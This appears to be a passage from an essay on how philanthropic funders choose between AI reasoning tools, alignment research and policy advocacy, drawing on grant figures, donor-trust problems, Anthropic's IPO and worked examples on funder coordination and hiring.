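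Ten foundations with public-interest mandates have committed $500 million to AI over five years and announced their first $18.1 million in grants in May 2026 (Griffin, 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*). One of those grants, for $3 million, pays for an initiative on AI and civic life. If these foundations can't fund alignment, they are the kind of funder for whom reasoning tools make the most sense.

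The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has almost the opposite mandate. OpenAI says the work the foundation wants to fund includes independent testing, safety standards and basic safety research, so alignment fits easily. The four aims of its AI resilience programme are biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, and reasoning tools aren't among them.

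### Reputation and a disputed restriction

Funders may also avoid grants that the law and their charters allow. *Inside Job* (Mintz, 2026) describes how the Trump administration and its allies pressured philanthropies in 2025 over causes such as climate change and voting rights. A foundation that has just faced this pressure may not want to join a fight over AI regulation or fund a fact-checker that contradicts politicians, but a grant for interpretability research is unlikely to upset anyone.

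Oliver Habryka gave Chen an example from AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, makes quick "speculation grants" to groups that can't wait for its main round. Habryka said that in 2026 the fund blocked these grants for all advocacy organisations, after leading about 25 of them to expect the money. He guessed the block had delayed between $3 million and $10 million.

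The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own documents neither confirm nor contradict this. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) mentions no ban on advocacy, but says the process may change considerably. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, including $200,000 as a speculation grant. Under its 2026 rules, the fund invites applications for policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy on animal welfare.

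Habryka helped design the system, so he knows it well, but he was also about to launch an alternative. Even if he is right, the fund delayed these grants and didn't rule out supporting advocacy later. The block gives any funder without such a restriction a reason to give more to policy, because 25 groups that had counted on quick money needed it from someone else. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, already considered US policy advocacy underfunded in 2025, according to its appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

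### Skill in judging products, and shares

Donors who can judge a product team but not an alignment proposal can rely on other people's judgement. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where funders can follow evaluators they trust, for a fee of 5% on top of each grant. Donors could still pick a bad evaluator, but being unable to judge interpretability proposals is a weak reason to fund tools instead.

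Willingness to own shares is more useful. A funder who only makes grants may struggle to support a company, while one who invests could get some of the money back and give it away again. Suppose a funder invests $1 million in a tools startup and expects to recover $600,000. The expected cost is $400,000, so the investment has to do only 40% as much good as a $1 million grant to be as cost-effective (ignoring the wait for the money).

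That advantage shrinks if ordinary investors would also like those odds, because the startup could then have raised the money without the funder. Funders can get the same advantage by investing in AI security companies, but not by funding advocacy groups, which have no shares to sell. Owning shares is therefore some reason to favor tools over policy, but a much weaker reason to favor them over alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit funder, both make grants and invest in companies.

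### What funders have paid for

Grants for reasoning tools have been small. The Future of Life Foundation's stipends for its 30 fellows in 2025 would have totaled between $750,000 and $1.5 million. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, the institute and FIRE, a free-speech group, give builders $1,000 to $10,000 and 90 days to make a prototype. They have backed more than 100 projects, but even 100 grants at the maximum would total only $1 million.

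The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included $750,000 for Metaculus, $170,000 for Sage Future, which works on forecasting, and $100,000 for the Plurality Institute, which studies technology and public life. Together these grants made up 3% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended. By a rough count, groups that mainly work on AI policy got about ten times as much.

These grants for reasoning tools total at most about $3.5 million. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, works on a much larger scale. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The foundation expects to pass $1 billion for 2026.

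Coefficient Giving also funds reasoning tools. Its forecasting team's *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, and stayed open until at least 30 January 2026. Twenty grants of $1 million would be about 2% of what the organisation expects to commit to technical safety and related work this year. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January. Coefficient Giving was therefore choosing among all three fields at the same time and put most of its money into safety, though a promising tools project could still have applied.

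The OpenAI Foundation has spent more on other causes so far. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes $40.5 million for 208 community groups in December 2025, $9.5 million to complete the first commitment, and another $50 million for 2026. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, mentions $100 million for life sciences, announced in April. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, includes a guess that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025.

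The bulletin's estimates for AI safety in 2026, including policy, add up to about $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice. That is more than three times the 2025 total. There is no similar total for policy alone.

### Money without projects

Reasoning tools get little funding, but some people close to the field doubt that the next dollar would do a great deal of good. Notes on field-building from Manifold, a prediction-market company, record conversations during and after the 2025 hackathon. According to the notes, money was less of a problem than in other young fields because several funders were interested, but there were no "shovel-ready uses for it", and founders are "super important".

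Suppose five teams are ready to build useful tools, each needs $500,000, and interested funders have set aside $4 million. The funders can pay for all five teams and have $1.5 million left, enough for three more. Another good builder would be valuable to the field because they could start a sixth team immediately, but an extra funder's $1 million would achieve nothing until a ninth team appeared.

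The notes are only a few people's impressions, and they predate some of the recent programmes. They probably don't apply to small prototypes, because the Cosmos Institute chose 24 winners from hundreds of applications in its second round. Teams that could use $500,000 well may be much rarer. *DeliberationBench*, a research project, was one of the Cosmos winners, and secondary accounts also credit it to the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship. If those accounts are right, two of the field's few funders backed the same people.

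The rest of AI safety is short of projects too. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, is launching a fund for early-stage work on advanced AI, betting that a lot of money will arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it.

But established alignment organisations can spend large sums now. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which has £27 million to give, received over 800 applications and announced its first 60 grantees. Many of the other applications were probably weak, but probably not all of them.

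The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where most grants concern AI risk, also had good projects left over. After its 2025 round, it published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn had paid for. Mowshowitz helped evaluate more than 200 applications in the 2026 round, and he says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would gladly have seen his choices get vastly more money than was available.

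A funder who cares about tools can still try to create founders, for example by paying a promising designer to work with officials for six months before choosing a product, or by paying for a department to test a forecasting system. Money may also matter more later, if computing power becomes the main cost of building tools. But a funder who simply announces another $5 million for reasoning tools may mostly compete with existing funders for the same few teams.

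Small funders may be better placed than large ones to find new founders. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, while Manifund's was about $26,000. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now its main constraint. If a $500,000 tools grant takes even a tenth as long to assess as the $160 million grant to Resolution, it uses far more staff time per dollar. A small funder that already knows several builders doesn't face this trade-off.

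### Why new donors give slowly

Habryka thinks new donors give less because it is hard to find someone they trust to distribute their money. A busy rich person has to hand the money to somebody else, but can't easily check whether that person's grants did any good. An adviser could favour friends, or take 5% of a fortune in fees, which might be many millions of dollars. Many donors therefore rely on someone they have known for years, but few people have an old friend who is also an excellent judge of AI safety projects. Habryka expected donors to commit a lot of money in 2026 but distribute very little of it.

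*Lightcone Commons* is his attempt to solve this. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors then choose which evaluators to follow, and the software shows where each additional dollar would go. Donors see this before committing any money and can still give nothing. If one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another would fund it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second donor pays the rest. Habryka expected the first round, due to finish in October 2026, to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

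Habryka complains that Coefficient Giving no longer publishes enough of its reasoning for outsiders to check, but some donors evidently trusted it anyway. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder, more than twice as much as the year before.

A lack of trust could also lead new donors to fund reasoning tools for bad reasons. Mowshowitz expects many of them to choose safe options that are easy to understand. Donors can try a forecasting app in an afternoon, which they can't do with a theory of how models form goals. The hackathon prizes are a sign that a good demonstration can win people over before anyone has checked whether the tool improves their decisions.

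Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which makes these problems more pressing. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. If shareholders gave away 0.1% of that, they would give $1.75 billion, about the same as the bulletin's 2026 forecast for all the AI safety funders it covers. Most of the shares belong to people and companies with no plans to give to AI safety, but a few hundred generous employees could make a large difference.

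They may not do so at once, since employees of newly listed companies often have to wait before selling shares. In their conversation, months before the listing, Chen mentioned a prediction that new giving could rise from about $100 million in 2026 to $10 billion in 2027, which Habryka thought was plausible. Even a tenth of that would greatly increase the money available without adding any founders. It would strengthen the case for builders in any field that lacks projects, and weaken the case for funders who have no special advantage.

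Anthropic employees may also hesitate to fund campaigns for laws that would bind their own company, or worry about how such grants would look. This restricts some policy grants, but these donors could still pay for alignment research at a university.

### Two funders and one startup

Suppose that another $1 million would add 50 units of good if it went to an alignment organisation and 30 if it went to a startup making reasoning tools. A funder free to give anywhere should choose alignment. If the funder is good enough at picking product teams that its grants to them do 1.5 times as much good as usual, the startup grant would add 45 units, still less than 50. The startup becomes the better choice only if the funder's skill multiplies the grant's value by more than about 1.7. The funder has to compare the two fields to know whether its skill is great enough.

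Now suppose a second funder's charter limits it to journalism, and its best alternative is to digitise old newspapers, which does nothing about AI risk. If it wants to reduce that risk, it should back the startup, provided the startup does some good. Whether alignment grants are worth 50 units or 500 doesn't matter, because the charter allows the funder to support the startup but not those grants. If the funder values the newspaper archive for other reasons, it should count losing the archive against the startup.

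The charter also has to be as narrow as it seems. If it allows the journalism funder to pay for AI reporting that adds 40 units, the funder should do that instead. A donor who merely prefers software, or has always given to software charities, is free to fund other work and should reason like the first funder.

The two funders can do better by coordinating. If the free funder backs the startup and the journalism funder pays for the archive, together they reduce AI risk by 30 units. If the journalism funder backs the startup instead, the free funder can move its $1 million to alignment, and together they reduce risk by 80 units. A restricted funder can therefore do the most good by paying for tools that unrestricted funders would otherwise support.

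The effect of taking over another funder's grant depends on what that funder does next. Coefficient Giving is shorter on staff time than on money, so taking over one of its tools grants mostly saves its staff hours that they could spend on another alignment proposal. A funder that has set aside a fixed amount for forecasting would look for another forecasting project.

### Where the new staff come from

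A large grant also affects where people work. At METR's advertised salaries, $1 million pays for two or three engineers for a year. If a tools startup hires them from consumer software, alignment loses almost nothing. But if one of them leaves an evaluation team where they would have added 20 units more than their replacement, the grant's net benefit falls from 30 units to 10. Losing two such people would make the grant harmful overall, at least for that year.

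This risk grows as funders offer more money. Coefficient Giving encourages organisations it supports to pay higher salaries to compete for talented people. Through Project Tailwind, it also looks for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, and it thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting something themselves. Some of those staff already work on safety, and anyone who leaves to found a tools company takes their knowledge of their former employer's models with them.

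A $160 million alignment organisation can also draw engineers away from a small tools startup that needs them, because it can afford to hire them. If it hires someone like B from the earlier example, that may be the better outcome.

Before approving a large tools grant, a funder can ask the founders whom they plan to hire and where those people work now. If most of them work at METR and UK AISI, the funder should ask those teams how long it would take to replace them. The funder could also pay for a recruiter to search ordinary software companies, or release the second half of the money only once the startup has found staff.
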